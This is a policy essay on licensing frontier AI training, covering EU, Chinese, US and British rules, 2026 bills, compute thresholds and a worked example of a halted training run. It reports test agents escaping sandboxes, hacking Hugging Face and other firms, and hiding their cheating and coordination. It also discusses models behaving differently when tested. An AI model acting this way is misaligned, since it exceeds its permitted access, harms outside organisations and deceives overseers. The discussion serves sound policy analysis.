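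The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, 10^25 FLOP. The developer of the 30-day run calculated earlier would know from its plan that the model would pass that threshold, so the notice could fall due before the run began, but the developer does not have to wait for a reply. The Commission can later demand information, test the model and order the company to withdraw it from the European market. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine the makers of such models began in August 2026. These sanctions mostly affect sales in Europe, so a company that trained a model only for its own use would have less to lose.

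China comes closest to requiring permission before training. A company that offers the public a chatbot able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, calls this a veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use. These requirements apply to services offered to the public, but the expert review under the 2023 ethics rules, described earlier, comes before work starts. A company planning a large general-purpose model that could mobilise public opinion might therefore have to wait for that review before training it. But the rules do not depend on a model's size, so they could cover a small model and miss a large one.

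| Place | What a developer must do | Does it wait for a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework, summarise internal risks, report incidents | No |
| New York, from 2027 | Register, publish a framework, report incidents | No |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Similar duties, with independent audits from 2028 | No |
| EU | Notify the Commission at 10^25 FLOP, then assess and reduce risks | No |
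| China, public services | Pass a security assessment and file the algorithm | Yes, before launch |
| China, listed research fields | Submit the project to an outside expert panel | Yes, before the work starts |

### Washington's reviews in 2026

At the start of 2026, the Trump administration was trying to limit AI regulation. The Hoover Institution lists a December 2025 executive order meant to override state AI laws and a March 2026 request that Congress set one national standard. In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had advanced hacking abilities. President Trump withdrew an ambitious draft order on frontier models, then signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

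The order, as printed in the Federal Register, has the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The NSA decides using secret tests of hacking ability. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government up to 30 days' access before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom officials help to choose. The order calls this arrangement voluntary and disclaims any mandatory licence.

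Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and the public lost access to both. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy group, reports that OpenAI then dropped its plan for an open launch of its GPT-5.6 model. On 26 June it offered the model to a small group of partners instead, after telling the government who was taking part, and said that officials had asked for the limited release. On 8 July the administration agreed to a broad launch.

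Officials finished the review framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The companies signed an accord on 29 September and agreed on dates on 3 December. The accord binds only its signatories and does not make unapproved training or release an offence.

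### The dispute over "de facto licensing"

Under de facto licensing, the law does not require permission but developers act as if it did. The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step in 2026 created a licensing system, but argues that the steps together did, because officials now set the standard a model must meet and decide who sees it early and when the public can have it. The government had also shown what could happen to a company whose model it did not want on the market.

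The administration replies that the programme is voluntary. According to *License to model* (2026), a note by the law firm HSF Kramer, officials present it as a balance between American leadership in AI and growing worries about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The order's wording partly supports the claim that the programme is voluntary, since a company that releases a model without showing it to anyone does not break the order. But the order's disclaimer covers only the section that sets up the reviews, and it does not limit the export-control powers that the Commerce Department used on 12 June.

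OpenAI's delay is the critics' best evidence, because the company said publicly that it had wanted an open launch and that the government had asked for a limited one. The Center for American Progress plausibly infers that OpenAI had taken note of Anthropic's treatment, but OpenAI might also have agreed to a 12-day delay to stay on good terms with the government, a large customer. OpenAI had a more immediate reason to cooperate than the British drug companies that obeyed a voluntary committee in the 1960s, because it had watched a competitor lose access to its market two weeks earlier.

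The term fits the release of the most capable American models in the summer of 2026, but not training. The reported restrictions all concerned who could use existing models, and no report describes an official approving or refusing a training run. Anthropic was soon releasing models to the public again, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a generally available Fable model on 9 November.

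The James Madison Institute objects to the leverage the arrangement gives the executive branch. A company cannot earn anything from a new model until officials allow its release, so officials can ask for concessions, which might begin with safety and later extend to what the model may say. The Center for American Progress worries about favouritism, since officials could secretly name one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. It distrusts the government partly because, in a separate dispute with Anthropic, the Department of Defense has been trying since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Even so, it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

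Other critics want a more formal system. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that Congress define each agency's role by statute. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already evaluates models for the government, would lead the testing, whereas the executive order relies mainly on intelligence and cyber-defence agencies. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that the government could keep the tests secret if it published a simpler screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers would know whether a review applied to them.

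War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* goes furthest, arguing that the Anthropic episode shows the voluntary approach failing and that the United States needs the kind of standing body the order was written to avoid. It adds that unpredictable pauses push customers towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. That is a reasonable argument for a statutory licence even from the companies' point of view. British embryo researchers work under published criteria and have a right of appeal, but US AI developers currently have no published criteria or appeal procedure.

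### The July incidents

In late July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later acknowledged that the system had also got into four other publicly available services. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) took part in the incident during a safety exercise. The agents were looking for answers to their assignment and tried to hide both the cheating and their coordination.

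Other companies had similar incidents. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), Anthropic disclosed three in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments run by other firms and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave the model internet access.

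In September ten House members from both parties cited the incidents when they urged House leaders to speed up pending AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cited them alongside the companies' earlier promises. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay releases if its models outpaced its safeguards, and Meta and OpenAI had said they would stop development in similar circumstances. Sanders argued that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to honour those promises.

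OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents happened during testing, so a system that checks models only at release would act too late to prevent similar ones. The incidents are weaker evidence for requiring a licence before training, because the failures lay in the test environments, at least one of which its operators had set up wrongly. A rule about how to contain a model under test would address those failures more directly. A development licence could include such a rule as a condition, much as the recombinant DNA guidelines of 1976 set containment levels.

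### Bills on testing, registration and emergency orders

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill's duties would apply to anyone who starts a training run above 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part in the programme and hand over details of a model's training and design. The main prohibition, quoted on Congress.wiki, would bar anyone who has not complied from deploying an advanced system, with a fine of at least $1 million a day. Publishing a model's weights would count as deployment.

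The duty to take part therefore begins with training, but the ban applies to release. The department would not have to approve a run before it started. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50 lists no later action. Another Senate bill would set up an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to models, compared with a maximum of 30 days in the executive order.

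The House has a more detailed proposal. In June 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a broad draft, the Great American AI Act. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* lists provisions on free speech, documenting models and heavier fines for AI-assisted fraud. The FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, text dated 22 July) concentrates on the most capable models. It resembles an earlier OpenAI plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises that plan as copying the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then overriding state laws.

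One clause of the FRONTIER Act is a registration requirement by the test applied earlier to Marlow, although it resembles a licence for training. A large developer, defined as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement contains only the company's name, offices, main owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to reject it. The fine for not filing is $10,000 a day.

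The bill would license auditors rather than AI companies. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. This resembles Ball's plan for private regulators, except that the bill protects the verifier, not the developer, from lawsuits. The verifier would report at least every six months and assess internal use of models as well as their release. It would have to judge whether a company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

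That is a harm-benefit test, but British inspectors apply theirs before an animal experiment begins, while a verifier would apply it to a company already at work. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would carry out the verifier's recommendations, and could keep training during that time.

Only an emergency order could stop the work. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days at first, then for renewable 90-day periods. The order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. The company could demand a hearing within ten days and later go to a federal court in Washington. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed the order could face ten years in prison.

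The FRONTIER Act would also make these orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent a repeat of the June export controls if the government gave that reason, but not if it gave a different one. Another clause would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in certain areas, including approval before training a model, if the purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. States could therefore no longer create their own training licences for that purpose, and the Act would not create a federal one.

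### What the superintelligence bill would license

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. News reports differ on whether it would require permission to train a model or only to deploy one. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times mentions approval before deployment. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a permit required for any work on advanced AI.

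The bill would require both a charter for the company and approval for each model, which explains the disagreement. Stan (2026), citing the text and the sponsors' section-by-section summary in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) describes the same authorisation to develop or distribute, and adds that each qualifying model would need separate approval before deployment. A company without a charter could not lawfully train such a model. None of these accounts mentions a further approval for each training run, so the bill would license the company and the release, but a chartered company would decide when to start a run.

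Stan reports that the bill would first impose an immediate pause on work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, lasting until the new department had its staff and rules in place. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act. According to Wilkins, the head of the new department could adjust the definition of advanced AI as the technology develops. But the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its compute threshold and not lower it, which would be a weakness if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation.

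| Bill | Before training | Before release | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Take part in a federal testing programme | Comply with the programme | Fines of at least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | File a company disclosure statement | Publish a report on the model | Emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risk |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Hold a government charter, after an initial pause | Get approval for the model | Disconnection of dangerous systems, loss of the charter, prison |

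No charter could permit superintelligence, just as no British licence can permit keeping an embryo past 14 days, but the limit on AI is much less exact. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined the banned systems as those that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models arguably come close to that description. The press release of 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. In both versions, the ban also covers systems able to disempower humanity. A company would still need to know whether a model would be banned before spending billions on training it.

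The penalties are the harshest in any of the bills. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies could be forcibly dissolved. Employees could also be barred from working in the industry for ten years. Some people the rules would cover support them, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and an engineer at Google DeepMind, who told the Associated Press that he was not speaking for his employer.

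Opponents mainly argue that China would carry on while American companies stopped. Sanders answers that the two countries would have to make an agreement, and cites Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. The bill would direct American policy towards such agreements, but its pause would begin whether or not China had signed one.

### The next Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said that a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence should top the party's agenda "on day one". Other Democrats have focused on data centres' electricity use and on product liability. Wilkins notes that it is unclear whether moderate Democrats will support the superintelligence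 bill.

Hearings seem more likely than a licensing law. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, and expects both hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). The Center for American Progress has asked for hearings on the export controls and the GPT-5.6 delay. Any bill would also need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. In September he announced plans for an "AI Force" and an official to lead federal AI policy. The Los Angeles Times describes him as resisting calls for greater oversight, though by then his officials were deciding with companies when the public could use their models. That experience may make the companies more willing to accept a statute, since they could prefer published rules to requests they dare not refuse.

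### Britain

British developers do not need a licence to train a model either. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new government promised requirements for the developers of the most powerful models. In November 2026 Parliament was still discussing what form they should take.

One proposed superintelligence bill would restrict "precursors" to superintelligence as well as superintelligence itself, so officials could act before anyone had built it. The definition of a precursor would then be the most important part of the law. As with embryo models under Britain's embryo Act, a vague definition could leave a company unsure whether its next ordinary model was legal.

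On 18 November 2026 a House of Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security*, which asks the government to set up a regulator. Ministers normally have two months to respond, so a formal response is due by mid-January 2027. A regulator would not necessarily require licences. Britain's 1978 genetic engineering rules, for example, at first required only notification.

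## Whether a licence for AI training could work like the earlier ones

The earlier licences relied on six conditions, though no regime fully met them all. Regulators knew what they were licensing, could judge much of the danger before the work began, and had the expertise and independence to refuse. The law gave them clear authority. Applicants could bear the delay and the cost, and the work was hard to do secretly or move abroad.

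In 2024, two groups of scholars examined how far AI meets conditions like these. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) compares AI with drugs. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may continue. Companies test more than they otherwise would because they want approval, and the results help the regulator decide sensibly. Most of the cost comes from the tests, not the decision.

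Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) are more doubtful in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, which considers licensing alongside disclosure, registration and auditing. They recall that when the geneticist Craig Venter announced a synthetic cell in 2010, commentators feared that amateurs would soon make viruses at home. A later study found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics. Guha's group worries that legislators will again target the wrong danger.

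### Defining what needs a licence

Drug regulation has the clearest definition of what it regulates. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA regulates a molecule even more than a company. Every dose contains the same substance, so results from thousands of patients are all evidence about the same drug. Embryo law is less clear, since judges had to decide whether it covered cloned embryos, but Parliament could amend the definition.

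An AI model keeps changing as its developer fine-tunes it and customers connect it to software that extends what it can do. Carpenter and Ezell see no obvious point at which a modified model becomes a new one that needs approval. Regulators also cannot easily tell how far test results for one version apply to the next.

A compute threshold avoids this problem by licensing the run instead of the model. Developers can calculate compute in advance, and inspectors can check it, much as inspectors can count days in an embryo laboratory. But better methods and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute every year, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering runs that produce the abilities that worried legislators.

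Estimates vary widely of how fast the compute needed for a given performance is falling. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that it fell almost threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still relies on that figure for the main training run. Ho now puts the fall at about tenfold a year when the training that follows the main run is included, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, gives a central estimate of twentyfold. The price of using a model has often fallen faster, but that partly reflects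 cheaper chips and companies' pricing.

If the compute needed falls r-fold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take this much in three years:

10^26 ÷ r^3 FLOP

The last column of the table shows how long that would take on 100 chips of the speed and utilisation assumed earlier.

| Yearly fall | Source of the estimate | Compute needed in three years | Time on 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
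| 2-fold | Epoch AI, low end | 1.3 × 10^25 | 10 years |
| 3-fold | Trend from 2012 to 2023 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, central | 10^23 | 29 days |
| 20-fold | MIRI, central | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4 days |
| 50-fold | Epoch AI, high end | 8 × 10^20 | 6 hours |

At the tenfold rate, a regulator that wanted to keep covering the same ability would have to lower its threshold to 10^23 and license anyone who could use 100 chips for a month, including university laboratories and small companies.

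Ho warns that the evidence is poor. Published estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, rest on few models, and do not fully capture the later stages of training. A tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. He doubts that better algorithms alone could explain such a gain, and credits much of it to better data, including text generated by other models.

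Developers can also stay under a threshold by giving a model more compute when it runs. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. They can also train a small model on a stronger one's answers (distillation) or adapt a model that someone else has published. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

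The best reply is that a threshold only has to cover the first models to have a dangerous ability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress among the leading models to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period it studied, while shared improvements in method raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. The compute needed to reach a given ability fell most, by up to 8,000-fold, for modest abilities that better models already had.

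Suppose a new hacking ability first appears in a licensed run of 10^27 FLOP. If the compute needed for it falls tenfold a year, other developers could reach it without a licence after about one year, or after about two if the compute falls threefold a year. The licence would give everyone else that much time to repair their software. A law could also let the regulator call in unusual projects below the threshold, though developers would then be less sure whether they needed permission.

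### Judging the risk before a run starts

Reactor engineers estimate the chance of an accident from the failure records of pumps and valves. Drug regulators know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have standard ways to measure them in large groups of patients. Reviewers of pathogen research never had comparable records or methods, and the ferret experiments surprised them.

AI developers can predict some results before they train a model. A model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as compute and data increase, and Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes how companies have used this pattern to decide on very large investments. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, also tried to predict practical test scores. They used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022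 to 2026 to estimate the best score a developer could expect on six benchmarks for a given amount of compute. When they fitted the estimate to older models and checked it against newer ones, it held up well on four of the six benchmarks, but the best scores in mathematics kept rising beyond the level predicted from compute alone.

A developer could therefore tell a regulator roughly how a planned model would do on familiar tests. Those forecasts are much less informative about unfamiliar abilities, and Caputo notes that some such abilities have appeared without anyone predicting them.

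Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of well-defined risks perhaps the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI. Regulators can sometimes list a product's possible harms without knowing their probabilities, but with AI they may be unable even to complete the list. Developers look for dangers by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to regulators' stress tests of banks, which cover only the scenarios that somebody has imagined. Before the 2008 crash, American regulators' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

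They also raise the possibility that training will teach a model to behave well in tests and differently elsewhere, in which case a regulator could not take good behaviour in a test at face value. Britain's AI Security Institute says the safety of advanced AI depends on oversight, including audits of models before release. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a study, based on 25 expert interviews, of how advances in AI could weaken that oversight.

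Guha and colleagues raise a different objection, that a standard needs a context. Engineers design crash tests to imitate real collisions, but nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when its developer trains it. They also found ChatGPT's advice on creating a pandemic substantially similar to Wikipedia's, so they suggest that controls on laboratories and materials might do more good. That comparison concerned a much weaker model than today's, and it doesn't carry over to hacking, because a model can carry out an attack itself, as the models OpenAI was testing did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

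Supporters of a licence can answer that a regulator doesn't have to predict exactly what a model will do. The NIH did not know in 1976 whether recombinant bacteria were dangerous, so it required containment that matched the type of experiment. An AI regulator could likewise require security and isolation strong enough for a more capable model than the developer expects, and then test the model as it develops. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, recommends tests at regular intervals during training, although he says the science of testing is in its infancy. Carpenter and Ezell caution that testers can always imagine the end of the world, so a regulator that responded to every imagined disaster with its strictest measure would approve nothing.

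### Finding a competent and independent judge

The HFEA has a lay majority on its board and sends research proposals to outside scientists. The NRC keeps inspectors at every nuclear power site. The Atomic Energy Commission had plenty of expertise but lost the public's trust because it also promoted reactors.

Most experts on AI work for the companies that a regulator would oversee. The American testing body, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department, and ordinary federal pay scales stop just short of $200,000 a year. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised research posts at up to £145,000, which is high for the civil service but modest for the industry. The institute has tested models before their release, but no British law entitles it to, so a developer that disliked the findings could refuse to share its next model.

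Bank regulators demand a lot of information. Carpenter and Ezell report that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022 and track hundreds of figures on each large bank every quarter. AI developers, by contrast, keep inconsistent records of their tests and have commercial reasons to withhold them.

It is also doubtful that a licensing agency would be independent. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, complained in July 2026 that nobody knew why officials had held back that summer's models or what would have made them safe enough. A licensing agency that kept its standards secret would face the same complaint. Companies might gain too much influence over it. Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state will license health occupations. They also fear that a single AI agency would duplicate the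 work of specialised ones. The FDA, for example, had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024.

The best reply is that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would produce few applicants. An agency that licensed a dozen developers could station inspectors at each of them, as the NRC does at power plants, and would need far fewer people than bank supervision does. Developers would also have reason to cooperate. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable company tries to stay in good standing with the agency that will judge its next product. AI developers are in much the same position because they replace their best models every few months.

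### Delay, cost and newcomers

The HFEA takes about three months to decide on a new embryo research licence, and American drug trials can begin after a 30-day wait. Such waits suit projects that last for years. The compute used to train the leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Guha and colleagues note that the FDA's median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018. If an AI licence took that long, the largest runs would grow almost fourfold while the applicant waited.

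Updates add to the burden, because a regulator has to decide when a changed model needs a new application. The FDA is trying out a partial solution for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can describe future changes in its first application and make them later without applying again, but it needs fresh approval to use the device in a new setting or on new kinds of patients. This arrangement works like the general permits described earlier, and is easier to set up for a device that reads X-rays than for a model with thousands of uses.

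Guha's group shares the worry that licensing favours established companies, and adds that onerous rules could amount to a partial ban for everyone else. Their evidence comes largely from occupational licences, such as those for doctors and plumbers, so it is weak evidence about a market with as few firms as large-scale AI training. These licences sometimes improved the quality of health care, but they also reduced employment and, historically, kept many African Americans out of skilled trades.

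Drug regulation is a closer comparison. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with a limited number of large firms, because a regulator can watch them and they can afford compliance staff. This creates a dilemma for critics and supporters of licensing alike, since the concentration that critics fear may be part of what would make a licence work.

At today's threshold, the licence would exclude few newcomers, because most could not afford such a large run anyway. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the chips alone would cost $144 million for the 30-day run calculated earlier. But if the regulator had to lower its threshold to 10^23, the smallest licensed run would cost about $140,000, and preparing the application might cost more than the training.

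Licensing would also harm open models. Outsiders who can download a model often find flaws that its developer missed, and Guha's group argues that licensing would make such discoveries harder. A regulator could reduce this harm by deciding on training and open release separately. It might let developers publish any model whose abilities were already available in other published models. This would protect most open research, but not the release of the most capable models.

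### Hidden, scattered and foreign training

Reactors are hard to hide. Unapproved drugs are somewhat easier to hide, but they rarely enter ordinary medicine because insurers will not pay for them and doctors will not prescribe them. Licensing has worked less well where people could conceal the activity, as He Jiankui did by forging his paperwork, or leave the country, as Eugène Magnan did by returning to France.

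Large training runs currently look more like reactors. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. He notes that relatively few data centres contain most of the world's AI computing power and that a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data centre has computing power equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At the utilisation assumed earlier, it could perform 10^26 FLOP in two days, while a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years.

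Control becomes much harder once the model exists. Barnett points out that a few chips can run a model that took thousands to train, and that the weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody can prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. This difficulty is the strongest argument for a licence before training, since a regulator might find a few dozen large data centres but could never find every computer with a copy of a dangerous model.

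A developer might try to avoid detection by spreading one run across many small sites. Such distributed training is becoming more practical. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends that clusters above a certain speed or memory capacity register with the government, and that investigators trace chips, examine company accounts and encourage whistleblowers. Barnett suggests asking internet providers to look for the traffic that such a run sends between sites, but accepts that a skilled operator might disguise it. These measures would probably catch a company with hundreds of employees, but would be less effective against a foreign intelligence service.

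This condition is hardest to meet for work done abroad. The Hoover Institution argues that no country can limit AI development alone, because the knowledge is public and companies everywhere can buy computing power. Supporters of licensing can point to drugs, where weaker European standards did not lower American ones. Carpenter and Ezell explain that Europe moved towards the stricter American approach, and that many observers now think Europe has gone further than the United States.

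The FDA's power over foreign drug companies would only partly carry over to AI. A foreign drug company has to satisfy the FDA before it can sell to Americans, but a foreign AI developer can serve customers over the internet, or keep its model and never sell it. The United States has some influence over such developers through the chips they need, and it already licenses remote access to large amounts of computing power for Chinese companies. Smugglers weaken those controls, as do manufacturers that redesign their chips to fall just outside the rules.

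Barnett proposes much more than a national licence. He wants governments to be ready to ban training above a threshold, move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that makes training more efficient, and let rival states inspect one another. A government that accepts weaker assurance could do much less and still control the developers within its borders, but they would face delays that their foreign competitors do not.

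### Legal authority in the United States

Canada's embryo agency failed because the country's Supreme Court found that the federal Parliament had no power to license most of what the agency was meant to license. A similar ruling is unlikely in the United States, where Congress has broad power over interstate commerce, but American developers could sue on other grounds.

Some would say that the licence violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The leading case concerns Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export such software. Judges ruled in his favour because programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas. They were more cautious about object code, which only instructs a machine. Their decision never became binding precedent. Mark and Scher conclude from this and later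 cases that the First Amendment probably protects an AI model's algorithms but not its weights.

A licence might be a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens. Courts almost never allow the government to forbid publication unless the speech threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher think a rule that classified AI research as secret would have to pass that test, but they expect courts to treat approval of models more leniently, as an administrative restraint with procedures that protect the applicant. A licence for training should be easier to defend than one for release, because a computation inside a company's data centre communicates nothing to the public.

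Congress would have to pass a new law, because under the major questions doctrine courts expect it to authorise an agency clearly before the agency takes control of something so economically important. The need for clear authorisation conflicts with the need to keep changing the threshold above which a training run requires a licence. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, consider comments and defend the result in court, and Mark and Scher doubt that this procedure can keep up with AI. A statute could help by letting officials adjust the threshold within stated limits, but wider limits would make it easier for opponents to argue that Congress had handed its lawmaking power to the agency.

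Developers also have a right to due process before the government takes away something the law entitles them to. Mark and Scher advise regulators to define what a licence entitles a company to do and when that entitlement begins. For example, if a licence covered only the next stage of a run, the company would have a weaker claim to finish the run.

Individual states could license AI training runs, much as the city of Cambridge requires permits for recombinant DNA work. A developer could move the run to another state, or sue on the ground that the state was burdening interstate commerce. Congress could also override state licences, as the FRONTIER Act would do for some purposes. A president probably cannot do so by executive order without support from a federal statute.

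### Three ways to design the licence

Carpenter and Ezell do not think these obstacles are permanent. Drug approval took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let officials act only against products already on sale, and approval before sale came later, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Carpenter and Ezell see today's reporting rules and testing institutes as experiments that could prepare for something stronger. Guha and colleagues similarly suggest trying out supervised "sandboxes" before licensing anyone. Carpenter and Ezell admit that if regulators learn this way, the worst accidents might happen before they know enough to prevent them.

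A government that wanted to license training could license the developer, each training run or the data centre. In Smith's example of combining these, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it.

| Condition | License the developer | License each run, with checkpoints | License the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definable object | A company above a spending limit | A run above a compute threshold that needs regular revision | Chips and buildings, which inspectors can count |
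| Risk known beforehand | Security, staff and past conduct | Forecasts, then tests of the partly trained model | Only the customers and the amount of computing |
| Competent judge | Auditors and security inspectors | Specialists who can test models at short notice | Engineers and accountants |
| Bearable delay | One review every few years | A review before each run and possible pauses | Little, once the site has its licence |
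| Reach | Misses companies below the limit | Misses runs that nobody declares | Can detect undeclared runs, but misses small or foreign sites |
| Legal authority | Resembles ordinary business licensing | Needs a detailed statute and quick appeals | Close to existing controls on remote computing |

Licensing the developer costs the least to administer, and it covers dangers that arise between runs, such as theft of a finished model. It resembles the 1876 licence for animal experimenters, because the regulator would approve who does the work but not examine each piece of it. A data-centre licence is the easiest to enforce, but its holder may know little about what a customer is training. Only a licence for each run requires someone to judge whether a particular model is safe to build. That licence relies on data centres to reveal runs that developers have not declared, so a government that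 chose it would probably need to license data centres too.

### One run from application to halt

Suppose that Calder, an invented company, wants to train a model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP. It has 200,000 chips of the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, so the run will take 58 days:

4 × 10^26 ÷ (200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 5 × 10^6 seconds

Four months before the run starts, Calder applies for a licence to a board of officials and outside specialists. Calder names one person who will answer for the run, as an embryo laboratory must. It describes its security, the isolated network on which it will test the model, and the data centre, which already has its own licence. It also forecasts the model's abilities from three smaller models it has trained. For example, it expects the model to succeed in 5 to 12 of 100 simulated break-ins to company networks a quarter of the way through the run, in 10 to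 20 halfway through, and in 20 to 35 at the end.

The board doubts that anyone can forecast so precisely, so it requires security strong enough for a model that succeeds in 50. It sets checkpoints at every 10^26 FLOP, about 14 days apart, and each approval covers training only up to the next one. Calder persuades the board not to require a pause for every test, because pausing would cost nearly $10 million a day at $2 per chip-hour. Instead, at each checkpoint Calder saves a copy of the model and gives the testers three days with it while training continues.

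At the first checkpoint the model succeeds in 9 break-ins, and the board lets the run continue. At the second it succeeds in 45. The testers find that the model often mentions in its written reasoning that it might be in a test, so they treat 45 as a minimum. Under the licence, the run must stop if any result is above the forecast range, whether or not the board thinks the model is dangerous. Calder must therefore stop the run within an hour, and the data centre's operator confirms from its own records that the chips have stopped.

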